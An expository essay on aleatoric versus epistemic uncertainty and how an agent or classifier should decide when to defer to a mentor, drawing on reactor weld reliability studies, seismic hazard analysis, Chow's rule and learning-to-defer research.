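They used a model of a weld in a reactor's cooling pipes. The model calculates when a crack starts, how deep it grows, and the pressure at which the cracked weld would burst after 60 years. Twelve inputs could be labeled either aleatoric or epistemic, including the residual stress (stress that welding leaves in the metal), the flow stress (a measure of the metal's strength) and constants from the cracking formulas.

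Unwin and colleagues ran seven comparable cases, with the same probability distribution for each input in all seven. One case treated all twelve inputs as aleatory and another treated them all as epistemic. The other five treated only some inputs as epistemic: the two stresses, two of the exponents in the cracking formulas, all four of these, the residual stress alone, or the flow stress alone. An eighth case also made the parameters of the two stress distributions uncertain. This changed the inputs themselves, so Unwin and colleagues left it out when they compared the pooled results.

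The simulation's outer loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs, and for each set the inner loop drew 3,000 sets for the aleatory inputs. This gave nine million burst pressures per case.

When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million runs, the label made almost no difference. A crack started within 60 years in 96.17% to 96.26% of runs, depending on the case, and the seven distributions of burst pressure were indistinguishable on a graph. This follows from the algebra above, since pooling averages over both layers. The small differences are sampling noise, which Unwin and colleagues used to check that they had drawn enough samples.

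They then tried a more conservative measure. For each outer draw, they averaged the burst pressure over the inner loop, then found the level that this average exceeds with 95% probability. That level differed by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals.

The results fell into two clusters, depending mainly on whether the residual stress was labeled epistemic or aleatory. When it is labeled epistemic, each outer draw fixes its value, so the average burst pressure is low for some draws and high for others. When it is labeled aleatory, every inner loop covers its whole range, so the averages are much closer together. The comparison included the eighth case, which had different inputs, but the clustering suggests that relabeling caused most of the spread.

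Unwin and colleagues took the 25th percentile of burst pressure in each inner loop, and then the 25th percentile of those figures over the outer loop. The result varied less between cases, but still too much for them to call it robust. The 5th percentiles were hard to compare because about 17% of the runs ended with a crack through the pipe wall and a burst pressure of zero.

They concluded that if analysts keep the distinction in models of this kind, the findings that support decisions will probably not, in general, hold when the labels change. Anyone who thinks the distinction is real would therefore need a more consistent and defensible basis for assigning the labels. This was a limited test on one simplified model, but the shift comes from arithmetic and depends little on the fact that the model was about welds.

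The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* considers a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through the wall. Suppose the crack starts after either 10 or 50 years and takes either 5 or 15 years to grow through, with even odds in each case. The chance of a leak within 30 years is 50%, because the starting time alone determines whether the pipe leaks by then.

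If the analyst labels the starting time epistemic, the chance of a leak is 0% for one outer draw and 100% for the other, and the analysis appears to show total ignorance. If she labels the growth time epistemic instead, every outer draw gives exactly 50%, and the analysis appears precise. As the Waterloo page explains, such bounds show how sensitive the result is to whichever variable is in the outer loop. They are not confidence bounds on the probability of a leak.

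### Percentiles in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers face the same choice when they decide how strong to make a building. A hazard curve gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each level. Each model of the site produces its own curve, so analysts can report the mean of the curves or a percentile across them, called a fractile.

The National Research Council panel pointed out that switching from random earthquakes to individual faults barely changes the mean curve but moves all the fractiles, including the median. Any decision that relies on a fractile therefore depends on an "essentially arbitrary choice" of how much epistemic uncertainty to put in the models. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose work the panel was reviewing, had noted that some analysts prefer the median because it is stable. The median does stay stable when the extreme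 models change, but relabeling the uncertainty moves it.

The panel favored the mean, except for risk estimates that later evidence is likely to revise. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* states no such exception in its summary. It argues that when a decision needs a single representation of the hazard, the mean is always preferable to a fractile, and that the mean also fits established practice in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

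### Reasons to keep the two apart

Many engineers keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate anyway, for reasons that do not depend on percentiles. SSHAC argued that separation makes results easier to communicate and more complete, and makes the analyst more disciplined. The panel did not think these reasons amounted to a clear rationale, but the SSHAC process remained in use, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the guidance for it two decades later. Slides from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission present the aleatory model as useful for quantifying and communicating uncertainty even if all uncertainty is epistemic.

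Li and colleagues add that engineers need to know which missing data matter most, and that a single failure probability can hide a very wide range. In their running example, the failure probability is 0.27% when the averages and standard deviations of load and resistance are treated as known. When they made all four uncertain, each with a standard deviation equal to 20% of its value, the mean failure probability rose to 2.2%, and the 95% interval ran from about 2 in 100 million to 16%.

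Communication mostly matters after the agent has decided to defer. Telling a mentor that the server may have a bug helps them know what to look for, while telling them only "1%" does not. This may lower the mentor's expected loss, but the expected-loss rule already accounts for that loss.

If the agent can investigate before it decides, the label affects which data are worth gathering. Suppose the agent in the bug version could first find out whether the bug exists. It would run the command if there were no bug, and defer with a loss of 2 if there were one. Its expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the check is worth up to 0.8. In the random version there is no bug to check for, and learning which model is correct is worth nothing.

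By contrast, knowing in advance whether the command will destroy the records is worth 0.98 in every version, because the agent would lose 2 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. Howard showed that knowing the outcome is always worth at least as much as knowing the probability. So the layers help an agent decide what to ask, provided someone can check for the bug. If nobody can, the agent must decide with what it already knows, and *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that uncertainty about probabilities is then not worth describing.

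New data can also raise the estimated probability of failure. Li and colleagues updated their example with five measurements of resistance and five of load. The failure probability's standard deviation fell from 2.2 times its mean to 0.8 times, which they describe as a 63% reduction in relative epistemic uncertainty. But the measured resistances averaged 43.6 instead of the expected 50, and the loads averaged 31 instead of 20. The 95% interval for the failure probability therefore moved up, to between 0.4% and 24%, and became wider in absolute terms.

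Hiding a wide range is less of a concern when the agent must decide now and only once, because a 2.2% chance of failure has the same expected loss whether the interval around it is narrow or wide. The range matters when the agent will make many decisions that depend on the same unknown fact, or will revise its estimate later.

Completeness seems to be the reason that matters most here. Suppose failure has a loss of 100 and, as before, deferring avoids it at a loss of 2. If the agent puts the probability of failure at 0.27%, the expected loss from acting is 0.27, so it acts. At 2.2%, the expected loss is 2.2, so it defers. No uncertainty has been relabeled, but the agent that uses 0.27% has left some of its uncertainty out of the average, and the invariance of expected loss doesn't protect against that. *Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making* finds that counting epistemic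 uncertainty may raise the probability of failure, especially where data are scarce or failures are very rare. A designer would particularly want an agent to consider deferring in those conditions.

In response to the argument from completeness, the National Research Council panel said that analysts need not label each component correctly as long as they count the total uncertainty. This is right, and it applies equally to an agent. The panel also observed that best estimates often give a hazard close to the mean. This is less reassuring, because the best estimate in Li and colleagues' example is too low by a factor of eight.

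Machine-learning systems can make the same omission. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen overall. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that calibrating a predictor after training gives a decision-maker no information about how far its prediction for a particular case may be from the truth. A Bayesian prediction, by contrast, averages over the models that remain plausible. An agent that uses expected loss to decide when to defer needs such an average and can compute it without labeling any of its uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic.

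## A deferral rule that compares expected losses

The oldest deferral rule based on expected loss is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed for pattern-recognition systems in papers from 1957 and 1970. A classifier can refuse to answer, or "reject" an input, and incur a fixed loss *c*. It rejects the input whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds *c*.

If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss of an answer is the probability that it is wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a loss of 0.2 for rejecting. The classifier answers when it gives one class a probability above 0.8, and rejects otherwise. The probability doesn't have to be exact, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. If the loss for rejecting were 0.5 or more, the classifier would never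 reject, because even a random guess between two classes is wrong only half the time.

Chow's rule does not distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If rejecting an input has a cost of 0.2, a classifier that gives its best answer a probability of 0.7 rejects the input, whether the other 0.3 comes from noise or from disagreement between models. But the cost of rejecting is the same for every input, which is odd if a person then has to decide, since people find some inputs much harder than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost *c*(*x*) that depends on the input *x*. This cost can include a mentor's expected loss on *x*.

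### Adding the mentor's expected loss

Let *L*<sub>agent</sub>(*x*) be the expected loss of the agent's best action on input *x*, and *L*<sub>mentor</sub>(*x*) the expected loss if the mentor decides, both judged from what the agent knows. Let *c* now be only the cost of deferring, such as the mentor's time, and let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it acts. The average loss over all inputs is

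$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[(1-r(x))\,L_{\text{agent}}(x)+r(x)\big(L_{\text{mentor}}(x)+c\big)\Big]$$

As long as deferring on one input doesn't change the losses on others, a designer can minimize this average one input at a time. The expression in brackets equals *L*<sub>agent</sub>(*x*) if the agent acts and *L*<sub>mentor</sub>(*x*) + *c* if it defers, so the agent should defer when

$$L_{\text{agent}}(x)>L_{\text{mentor}}(x)+c$$

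This expected-loss rule extends easily to several mentors, or to an agent that can also abandon the task, since the agent picks the option with the lowest total expected loss.

Neither side of the inequality separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so relabeling the agent's uncertainty cannot change the decision if the agent's predictions stay the same. The right side averages over what the mentor might know or have seen, including whether the mentor peeked at the covered coin.

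Unlike Chow's rule, this rule requires the mentor's expected loss on the particular input, not just the mentor's overall accuracy.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a model on the combined loss of model and mentor. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the mentor has the same expected loss α on every input. The rule then becomes *L*<sub>agent</sub>(*x*) > α + *c*, which is Chow's rule with a different fixed cost.

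They illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If the model is wrong on 40% of these cases and the doctor on 45%, deferring raises the error rate, even before counting the cost of the doctor's time. On another condition, the model might be wrong 10% of the time and the doctor 1%. With a deferral cost of 0.05, the model should defer there, although it is much more confident.

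Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the rule for classification with several classes. If there is no penalty for asking the expert, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the input. They give an example of an expert with side information, meaning facts the expert can observe and the classifier cannot.

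In the example, a classifier that can only draw straight boundaries has to separate two classes. The data come from two groups, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. In one part of that group, the classes are separated by a complicated curved boundary. In the other part, they overlap on everything the classifier observes, and the expert uses side information to tell them apart. A more flexible classifier could learn the curved boundary from enough data, but more data would not help with the overlap. Most people would therefore call the uncertainty epistemic in the first part and aleatoric in the second, but the classifier should defer in both because the expert makes no errors in either.

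The classifier is useful for the smaller group, since a straight boundary separates its classes. If a designer trains the classifier without considering the expert, training fits it to both groups at once, and it probably fits neither. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In 200 simulated problems of this type, joint training raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over training a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then comparing their confidence.

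A rule that considers only the mentor can also do badly. In another of their tests, a simulated mentor recognized some of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. One system deferred whenever an image seemed to be of a kind the mentor knew, however confident the classifier was. On average, it was 1.9 points less accurate than the system that also considered the classifier's confidence.

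### Four bets at even odds

A small example shows how much a label-based rule can lose. Suppose an agent has to choose between two answers, an error has a loss of 1, and deferring costs 0.1. The agent meets four kinds of case equally often, and in all of them it gives each answer a probability of one half:

- In case A, the answer depends on a coin that nobody has tossed yet.
- In case B, the coin has landed and the mentor has seen it, but the agent still models it as a fair toss.
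- In case C, a fixed rule determines the answer, and the mentor knows the rule but the agent doesn't.
- In case D, a fixed rule determines the answer, and neither of them knows it.

The agent's model labels its uncertainty aleatoric in A and B and epistemic in C and D. The agent's own expected loss is 0.5 in all four. The mentor's expected loss is 0.5 in A and D, so deferring has a total expected loss of 0.6 there. In B and C the mentor is always right, so deferring has a total loss of 0.1.

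| Case | Label in the agent's model | Never defer | Defer on total uncertainty | Defer on epistemic uncertainty | Compare expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin not yet tossed | Aleatoric | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: mentor has seen the coin | Aleatoric | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C: mentor knows the rule | Epistemic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D: nobody knows the rule | Epistemic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
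| Average | | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.30 |

Deferring is worthwhile in B, which has no epistemic uncertainty, but not in D, which has plenty. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deferral to be worthwhile. The epistemic rule does worse than a rule based on total uncertainty, which here means deferring every time. Deferring only on aleatoric uncertainty would also average 0.425, as would deferring at random half the time.

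A defender of the intuitive rule could reply that the agent has mislabeled case B, since the coin has already landed. With that correction, the agent defers in B, C and D, and its average loss falls to 0.325. It still adds to its loss by asking for useless advice in D. Calling the uncertainty in D aleatoric, because nobody available can reduce it, would lower the average loss to 0.30, the same as for the expected-loss rule. But this makes the label circular again, because the agent has to estimate the mentor's loss before it can apply the label.

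The average loss of 0.30 is for an agent that knows which of the four cases it is in. If the agent knows only that the cases are equally common, the mentor's expected loss is 0.25, so the agent defers every time and its average loss is 0.35. Telling it whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic wouldn't help, because the mentor knows the answer in half of the cases of each type. Telling it whether the mentor knows the answer would lower its average loss by 0.05.

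These results depend on the arbitrary assumption that the four cases are equally common. If B and D were rare, the label would be a good guide.

### When the agent's own confidence is enough

Many working systems ignore the mentor's loss and do well. In a cascade, a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one, usually when its confidence is low. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) investigates why this works so often and when it fails.

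They start by limiting the share of inputs the larger model may handle. Under mild assumptions, this limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty *c* per deferral, and a tighter limit means a higher penalty. The best rule is then the expected-loss rule with errors as the loss, which defers when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the smaller model's by more than *c*.

A rule based on confidence alone is as good as this one, at every deferral rate, if two rankings of the inputs agree. The first ranks inputs by the agent's chance of being right. The second ranks them by the agent's chance of being right minus the mentor's. (Jitkrittum and colleagues state this for the agent's true chance of being right, which its reported confidence may not match.)

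Suppose the agent is right on three inputs with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the mentor with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. The differences are −0.05, −0.2 and −0.3, so ranking the inputs by confidence or by difference gives the same order. If deferring adds a loss of 0.1, the agent should defer on the second and third inputs, and any confidence threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 achieves this. Now suppose the mentor is right on the third input with probability only 0.5. The agent should then defer on the second input alone. No confidence threshold can do that, since any threshold that makes the agent defer on the second input also makes it defer on the third.

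The condition always holds if the mentor's chance of being right is the same on every input, as when the mentor is always right. Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule in this case. The condition also holds if the mentor is better on some inputs than on others, as in the first version of the example, provided the order stays the same.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which it doesn't, and tested each on image classification.

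In the first case, the larger model is a specialist. The smaller model was trained on all the classes in a large image collection, 119 of which are kinds of dog. The larger model was trained on all the dog images but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, comparing the two models' confidence was little better than using the smaller model's confidence alone. At 4% and 2%, the comparison was clearly better, because the rule that used only the smaller model's confidence sent the larger model non-dog images, on which it was often worse than the smaller model.

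The second is label noise. Images in up to 25 of 100 classes received random labels during training, so neither model could do better than chance on them. The smaller model had low confidence on these images, so it deferred on them without improving accuracy.

The third is distribution shift. Both models were trained on data in which some classes had 500 images each and the others had 50, then tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor predictor of where the larger model would do better.

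In all three, a small additional network improved the choice of inputs to defer. It learned from past cases to predict how well the larger model would do, using only the smaller model's outputs, so the system could decide whether to defer without running the larger model. Such a network can overfit, and errors in the estimated losses can cancel the benefit.

The label-noise test resembles case A, since nobody can predict a random label. The intuitive rule, which defers only on epistemic uncertainty, would correctly keep those images if the agent measured that uncertainty well. The specialist test is closer to case D. The smaller model's uncertainty about an unusual bird is at least partly epistemic, because a better-trained model could identify the bird, but the dog specialist can't. The intuitive rule would probably defer the bird to the specialist anyway, which is the same mistake the confidence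 rule makes.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in agents that carry out long tasks. The researchers replayed runs of agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. They stopped each replay at some point and tried all three available options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. This gave them the result of every option from the same state, which ordinary records don't contain.

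They then trained the same kind of predictor on different targets. Training it to predict whether the agent would fail led to decisions that fell short of the best option by 0.51 on average, on a scale where success is worth about 1 and failure about −1. Training it to predict the value of handing over reduced the shortfall to 0.09. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Where quitting was best, the task generally could not be saved, whoever took over.

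Zhang and colleagues rescaled a confidence score so that its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the quality of the decisions stayed the same. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the states, so any split made by a threshold on the new score could already be made by a threshold on the old one.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a stronger language model took over whenever the agent handed off. A system that acted on predicted failure handed off 48% of tasks and completed 37% of all tasks successfully. A system trained on the results of each option handed off 35% and had an overall success rate of 45%. Handing off every task gave a success rate of 40%. Some of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to quit, since the test didn't separate these from decisions about when to hand off. The benefit was also much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, where handing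 off meant that the same model checked its own answer. Still, the live test is good evidence that an accurate estimate of the agent's own risk can be a poor basis for deferral.

A mentor's involvement can also do harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a critic model interrupted agents mid-task to correct them. Agents that usually succeeded did worse with the critic, sometimes much worse, and agents that usually failed improved by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The agents still made the decisions themselves, so this was not quite deferral, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an interruption rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded. If a fifth of runs would have failed, interrupting every run rescues 6% of all runs and ruins 8%. If four fifths would have failed, it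 rescues 24% and ruins 2%. An agent should include this harm in the expected loss of deferring.

### Reweighting the labels by the mentor's loss

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, derive the expected-loss rule differently. They start with a trained agent and find the distribution of inputs that would suit it best. This "ideal" distribution minimizes the agent's average loss plus a penalty for differing from the real distribution. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution multiplies the frequency of each input by exp(−*L*<sub>agent</sub>(*x*)/γ) and rescales. This makes inputs on which the agent does badly rarer, and the temperature γ controls how much rarer.

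The mentor has an ideal distribution too. The agent should defer on inputs that are relatively more common in the mentor's ideal distribution than in its own. Apart from a constant, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\exp(-L_{\text{agent}}(x)/\gamma)}{\exp(-L_{\text{mentor}}(x)/\gamma)}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{L_{\text{agent}}(x)-L_{\text{mentor}}(x)}{\gamma}\right)$$

This ratio is at most exp(−*c*/γ) exactly when the agent's expected loss exceeds the mentor's by at least *c*, so a threshold on the ratio gives the expected-loss rule.

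A designer can't easily compute these weights, because they depend on the expected loss for each input, and training data usually contain only one label per input. Soen and colleagues therefore also reweight input-label pairs, using the loss on each pair, and add up the weights for each input. This version is easy to estimate, but it no longer matches the expected-loss rule exactly.

They show what it does correspond to. Let η<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) be the real probability of label *y* for input *x*, and ℓ<sub>mentor</sub>(*x*, *y*) the mentor's loss if *y* is the true label. The "expert-tilted" probability is

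$$\tilde\eta_y(x)\;\propto\;\eta_y(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_{\text{mentor}}(x,y)}{\gamma}\right)$$

The tilted probabilities give less weight to labels that the mentor would get wrong. Soen and colleagues prove that whenever the practical version defers, Chow's rule (in the two-party form above) would also defer under the tilted probabilities. They point out that the original probabilities describe only the aleatoric uncertainty in the labels. Under the tilted probabilities, ambiguity is a reason to defer when it favors the mentor.

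Taken literally, the tilted probabilities overstate the mentor's accuracy. Suppose labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the agent would answer 0 while the mentor would answer 1. Each is wrong half the time, so deferring can't help. At a temperature of 0.5, the tilt multiplies the probability of label 0 by about 0.14. After rescaling, label 1 has a probability of 0.88, so the mentor looks far better than the agent and the tilted form of Chow's rule would defer.

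The practical version would not defer here. The agent's and the mentor's average weights are both (1 + 0.14)/2, so their ratio is 1, which is above the threshold of 0.82 for a cost of 0.1. The theorem guarantees only that the practical version defers on no more inputs than the tilted rule, and in this example it defers on fewer. For losses that only count errors, Soen and colleagues also prove that the method can recover the exact expected-loss rule at any chosen cost, if the agent and the mentor have suitably different temperatures.

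They tested it on photographs and medical images with label noise, rare classes and specialist mentors. On clean data it did about as well as other methods, and on the altered data it usually came first or second. It was consistently better than deferring on low confidence. In their setup, the mentor's answer depends only on the input the agent also receives, which excludes a mentor who has seen the coin, as in case B.

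These formulas don't measure how much the agent could still learn. Both versions include the mentor's loss, but they have no separate term for the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

### Epistemic uncertainty as a proxy

All these methods need some record of how the mentor performs, which a designer may not have if the mentor is new or has answered too few questions of the relevant kind. An agent can estimate its own epistemic uncertainty without that record. The best defense of the intuitive rule is that epistemic uncertainty can serve as a proxy for the benefit of deferring when the mentor's loss is unknown.

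To see when this works, split the agent's expected loss into its aleatoric part *A* and its epistemic part *E*, as before. A mentor can do better than the agent in two ways. The mentor may observe more, which removes some amount *S* of the aleatoric part. Or the mentor may have learned more, which removes some amount *K* of the epistemic part. The mentor's expected loss is then *A* + *E* − *S* − *K*, and the expected-loss rule becomes

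$$S(x)+K(x)>c$$

In the four cases, *S* is 0.5 in B and *K* is 0.5 in C, and both are otherwise zero. *K* can also be negative, as it is for a doctor who knows less than the model about unpigmented melanomas.

The agent can estimate *E*, but the decision depends on *S* + *K*. If the mentor knows the correct model and sees only what the agent sees, *S* is zero and *K* equals *E*, so the intuitive epistemic rule of deferring when *E* exceeds *c* is exactly right. Deferring on total uncertainty does worse here. If A and C are the only cases and are equally common, its average loss is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the epistemic rule.

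The rule can also handle a mentor who doesn't know everything. If the mentor's extra knowledge removes the same share *k* of the agent's epistemic uncertainty on every input, the agent should defer when *E* exceeds *c*/*k*. For example, if *k* is one half and *c* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The designer only has to estimate *k*, which is much easier than estimating the mentor's loss on each input.

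Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested the proxy under nearly these conditions. A simulated robot performed ten household tasks and could refer a starting situation to a supervisor. The supervisor had the same design and received the same camera images and instructions, but it had trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks, while the robot had initially trained on only three of them and thirty other tasks. Keller and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by how far a situation was from those in the robot's training data, without using any information about the supervisor.

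They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than choosing referrals at random and 1 means as good as choosing in hindsight. Two versions of their measure scored 0.50 and 0.51. Disagreement between two separately trained robots, the more common measure of epistemic uncertainty, scored up to 0.48. Three measures that mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty scored 0.29, −0.06 and −0.13. Keller and colleagues explain that referring a situation brings no expected gain if its randomness affects the robot and the supervisor alike.

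The proxy worked mainly by distinguishing between tasks. Counting the robot's training demonstrations for each task was alone enough to score 0.52. When the robot, after some further training, had to choose between situations within the same task, the best score was 0.11. Much of the remaining variation was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no measure taken at the start could predict. Keller and colleagues then altered the images and instructions in ways that the supervisor had trained on but the robot had not. Using one of their measures to choose referrals within tasks then worked better than using disagreement between robots. The proxy seems to work best where the agent is unfamiliar with something that the mentor is known to have learned.

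A proxy based on *E* misleads when the mentor's knowledge is uneven. If the mentor is a specialist, *K* is close to *E* on some inputs and zero or negative on others. A high *E* may then mean only that the mentor doesn't know the subject either, and the proxy would send the mentor the question anyway. This may be common for an agent that defers on whatever is new to it, since some things are new to everyone.

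*E* is also a poor guide when the mentor has side information, because it does not depend on *S*. The agent may find signs of side information in the mentor's past answers, but not in its own uncertainty. If B and D are the only cases and are equally common, the epistemic rule has an average loss of 0.55, which is worse than never deferring, because the agent acts when the mentor has seen the coin and defers when the mentor knows as little as it does.

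Most settings contain a mixture of the four cases, which give a rough idea of when the epistemic rule does better than deferring every time. The rule saves 0.1 in each case like A, where nobody has tossed the coin, and loses 0.4 in each case like B, where the mentor has seen it. It therefore does better only if cases like A are more than four times as common as cases like B. A higher deferral cost lowers this ratio. At a cost of 0.25, cases like A only need to be more common than cases like B.

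For a chatbot whose mentor is the user, the proxy can lead to the wrong decision, because the user knows what the request means but often doesn't know the facts the chatbot is missing. Lin and colleagues accordingly recommend that the chatbot ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which they class as aleatoric uncertainty, and search or defer to someone else when it doesn't know a fact. The label helps select the mentor here because users tend to have a low expected loss on questions about their own intentions and a high one on most others.

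## What the mentor knows that the agent does not

The definition of epistemic uncertainty doesn't specify where the extra data or better model would come from. When a chatbot is asked about "the library", one question to the user would help it more than a thousand timetables would. For an agent with a mentor, knowing whether the mentor could reduce its uncertainty is more useful than knowing whether any source could.

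Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues make this idea precise in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action, which equals the variance when the loss is squared error. They then define how much specified new data would reduce that uncertainty on average.

The result depends on the loss, how the agent learns from data, and the policy for collecting the data. Uncertainty splits into reducible and irreducible parts only in the limit of infinite data collected under one such policy. Since nobody has infinite data, Bickford Smith and colleagues advise putting less emphasis on that split and instead estimating how much a finite amount of data would reduce the uncertainty. Deferral is an extreme case, because the new data are usually a single message from the mentor.

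### The value of a message

Let *M* be a message that the mentor could send, whose content the agent does not know yet. Putting it in the place of the new data gives

$$V(M)=\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,y)\mid M\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the expected loss of the agent's best action now. The second is the expected loss of its best action after it has read the message, averaged over the messages the mentor might send. The difference is the value of information, an idea that Lin and colleagues trace to a 1966 paper by Howard. If this value exceeds the fee for asking, the agent should ask. For the covered coin, the mentor's message is worth *q*/2, where *q* is the probability that the mentor has seen the result. Deferring saves the same amount before the fee.

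The XOR example shows how much the source of uncertainty matters. The outcome *y* is 1 if two coins, *x* and *u*, differ. An error has a loss of 1, and three agents each start with an expected loss of 0.5, but for different reasons. The first knows the rule but sees only *x*. The second sees both coins but has no idea which of the 16 possible rules applies. The third sees both coins and has plenty of data, but it can use only logistic models, which cannot represent XOR.

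| Agent | Label under the entropy formula | Value of more past examples | Value of a report of *u* | Value of a fully informed mentor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule, sees only *x* | Aleatoric | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sees both coins, doesn't know the rule | Epistemic | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sees both coins, logistic models only | Aleatoric | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The label correctly predicts the value of more past examples in all three rows, which is what it was designed to do. But it doesn't help predict the last column. The first and third agents get the same label, although a report of *u* helps only one of them.

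The value of a source also depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that knows the rule but sees neither coin gains nothing from learning *x* or *u* alone, but gains 0.5 from learning both. A designer therefore can't rate each source once and add up the ratings.

A message can reduce an agent's uncertainty without improving its decision. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two answers. A message would make it certain of that answer three times in four, and would otherwise lower its confidence to 60%. On average the message removes 0.23 bits of entropy, about half of the total. But the agent gives the same answer in both cases, so its expected loss is 0.1 with or without the message.

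In the same example, one of the two possible messages raises the agent's expected loss from 0.1 to 0.4. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that particular data can increase uncertainty in this way. The average expected loss over the possible messages cannot rise, however, because after any message the agent can still take the action it would have taken without it.

This guarantee assumes that the agent interprets the message correctly. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time and believes its mentor is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will follow the mentor whenever they disagree. If the mentor is actually right only 60% of the time, the advice raises the agent's error rate from 25% to 40%.

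### Asking and deferring

An agent that defers gives up the second minimum in the formula. The mentor chooses the action, and the agent's knowledge affects that choice only if the mentor also has it. Deferring can therefore raise the expected loss even when it carries no penalty.

An agent that asks for the mentor's answer can always copy it, which gives the same loss as deferring. So if asking and deferring carry the same penalty and the agent weighs the answer correctly, asking can do no worse than deferring. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple example that asking can do much better. Each case has a label from 0 to 3, equal to *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are binary features. The agent sees only *x*₁, which might summarize a patient's vital signs. The mentor sees only *x*₂, which might come from a conversation with the patient.

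The agent and the mentor can each narrow the label down to two possibilities and have to guess between those, so each is right half the time. Pugnana and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing which of them decides can do better than one half, so deferring does not improve accuracy here. If the mentor instead reports *x*₂ when asked, the agent is always right, which raises accuracy by 0.5.

The cap of one half depends on the mentor guessing the missing feature at random. If the mentor always assumes that *x*₁ is 0, an agent that sees *x*₁ knows when this assumption is correct. It can defer in those cases and guess in the others, which makes it right 75% of the time. When deferring is an option, the agent can therefore use some of what it knows, but only to choose who decides.

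The agent can infer the feature *x*₂ from the mentor's answer, so the mentor doesn't need to report it. *x*₂ must be 0 if the mentor answers 0 or 1, and 1 if the mentor answers 2 or 3. By combining *x*₂ with *x*₁, the agent can be right every time, even though the mentor is wrong half the time.

When the number of questions is limited, the best rule has the same form as the expected-loss rule. Pugnana and colleagues compare the expected loss of a model working alone with that of a model that also receives the mentor's input. They consult the mentor where the difference is largest, provided it exceeds a threshold set by the limit on questions.

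Their test on about 4,400 chest X-rays showed a smaller benefit than the example. At least three physicians had checked each image for four conditions. When a simulated expert said only whether the patient was healthy, asking was no better than deferring. When the enriched model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5% over deferral, with the model asking about 90% of images. The model and expert together beat each of them alone only when the model asked about at least 95% of images. The simulated expert in the first version stood for a single physician, so some of the gain may have come from pooling several physicians' opinions rather than from the more detailed answers.

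Deferring is still useful when a mentor cannot put what they know into a message, or when the agent does not know how to weigh it. People can have the second problem too. *Should I Stay or Should I Show* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles, so that a person makes every decision and a system chooses when to show them extra information, such as a model's prediction. The paper defines the value of showing the information as how much it reduces the person's expected loss. Under a budget, the best policy shows information where this value is highest, and never where it is negative.

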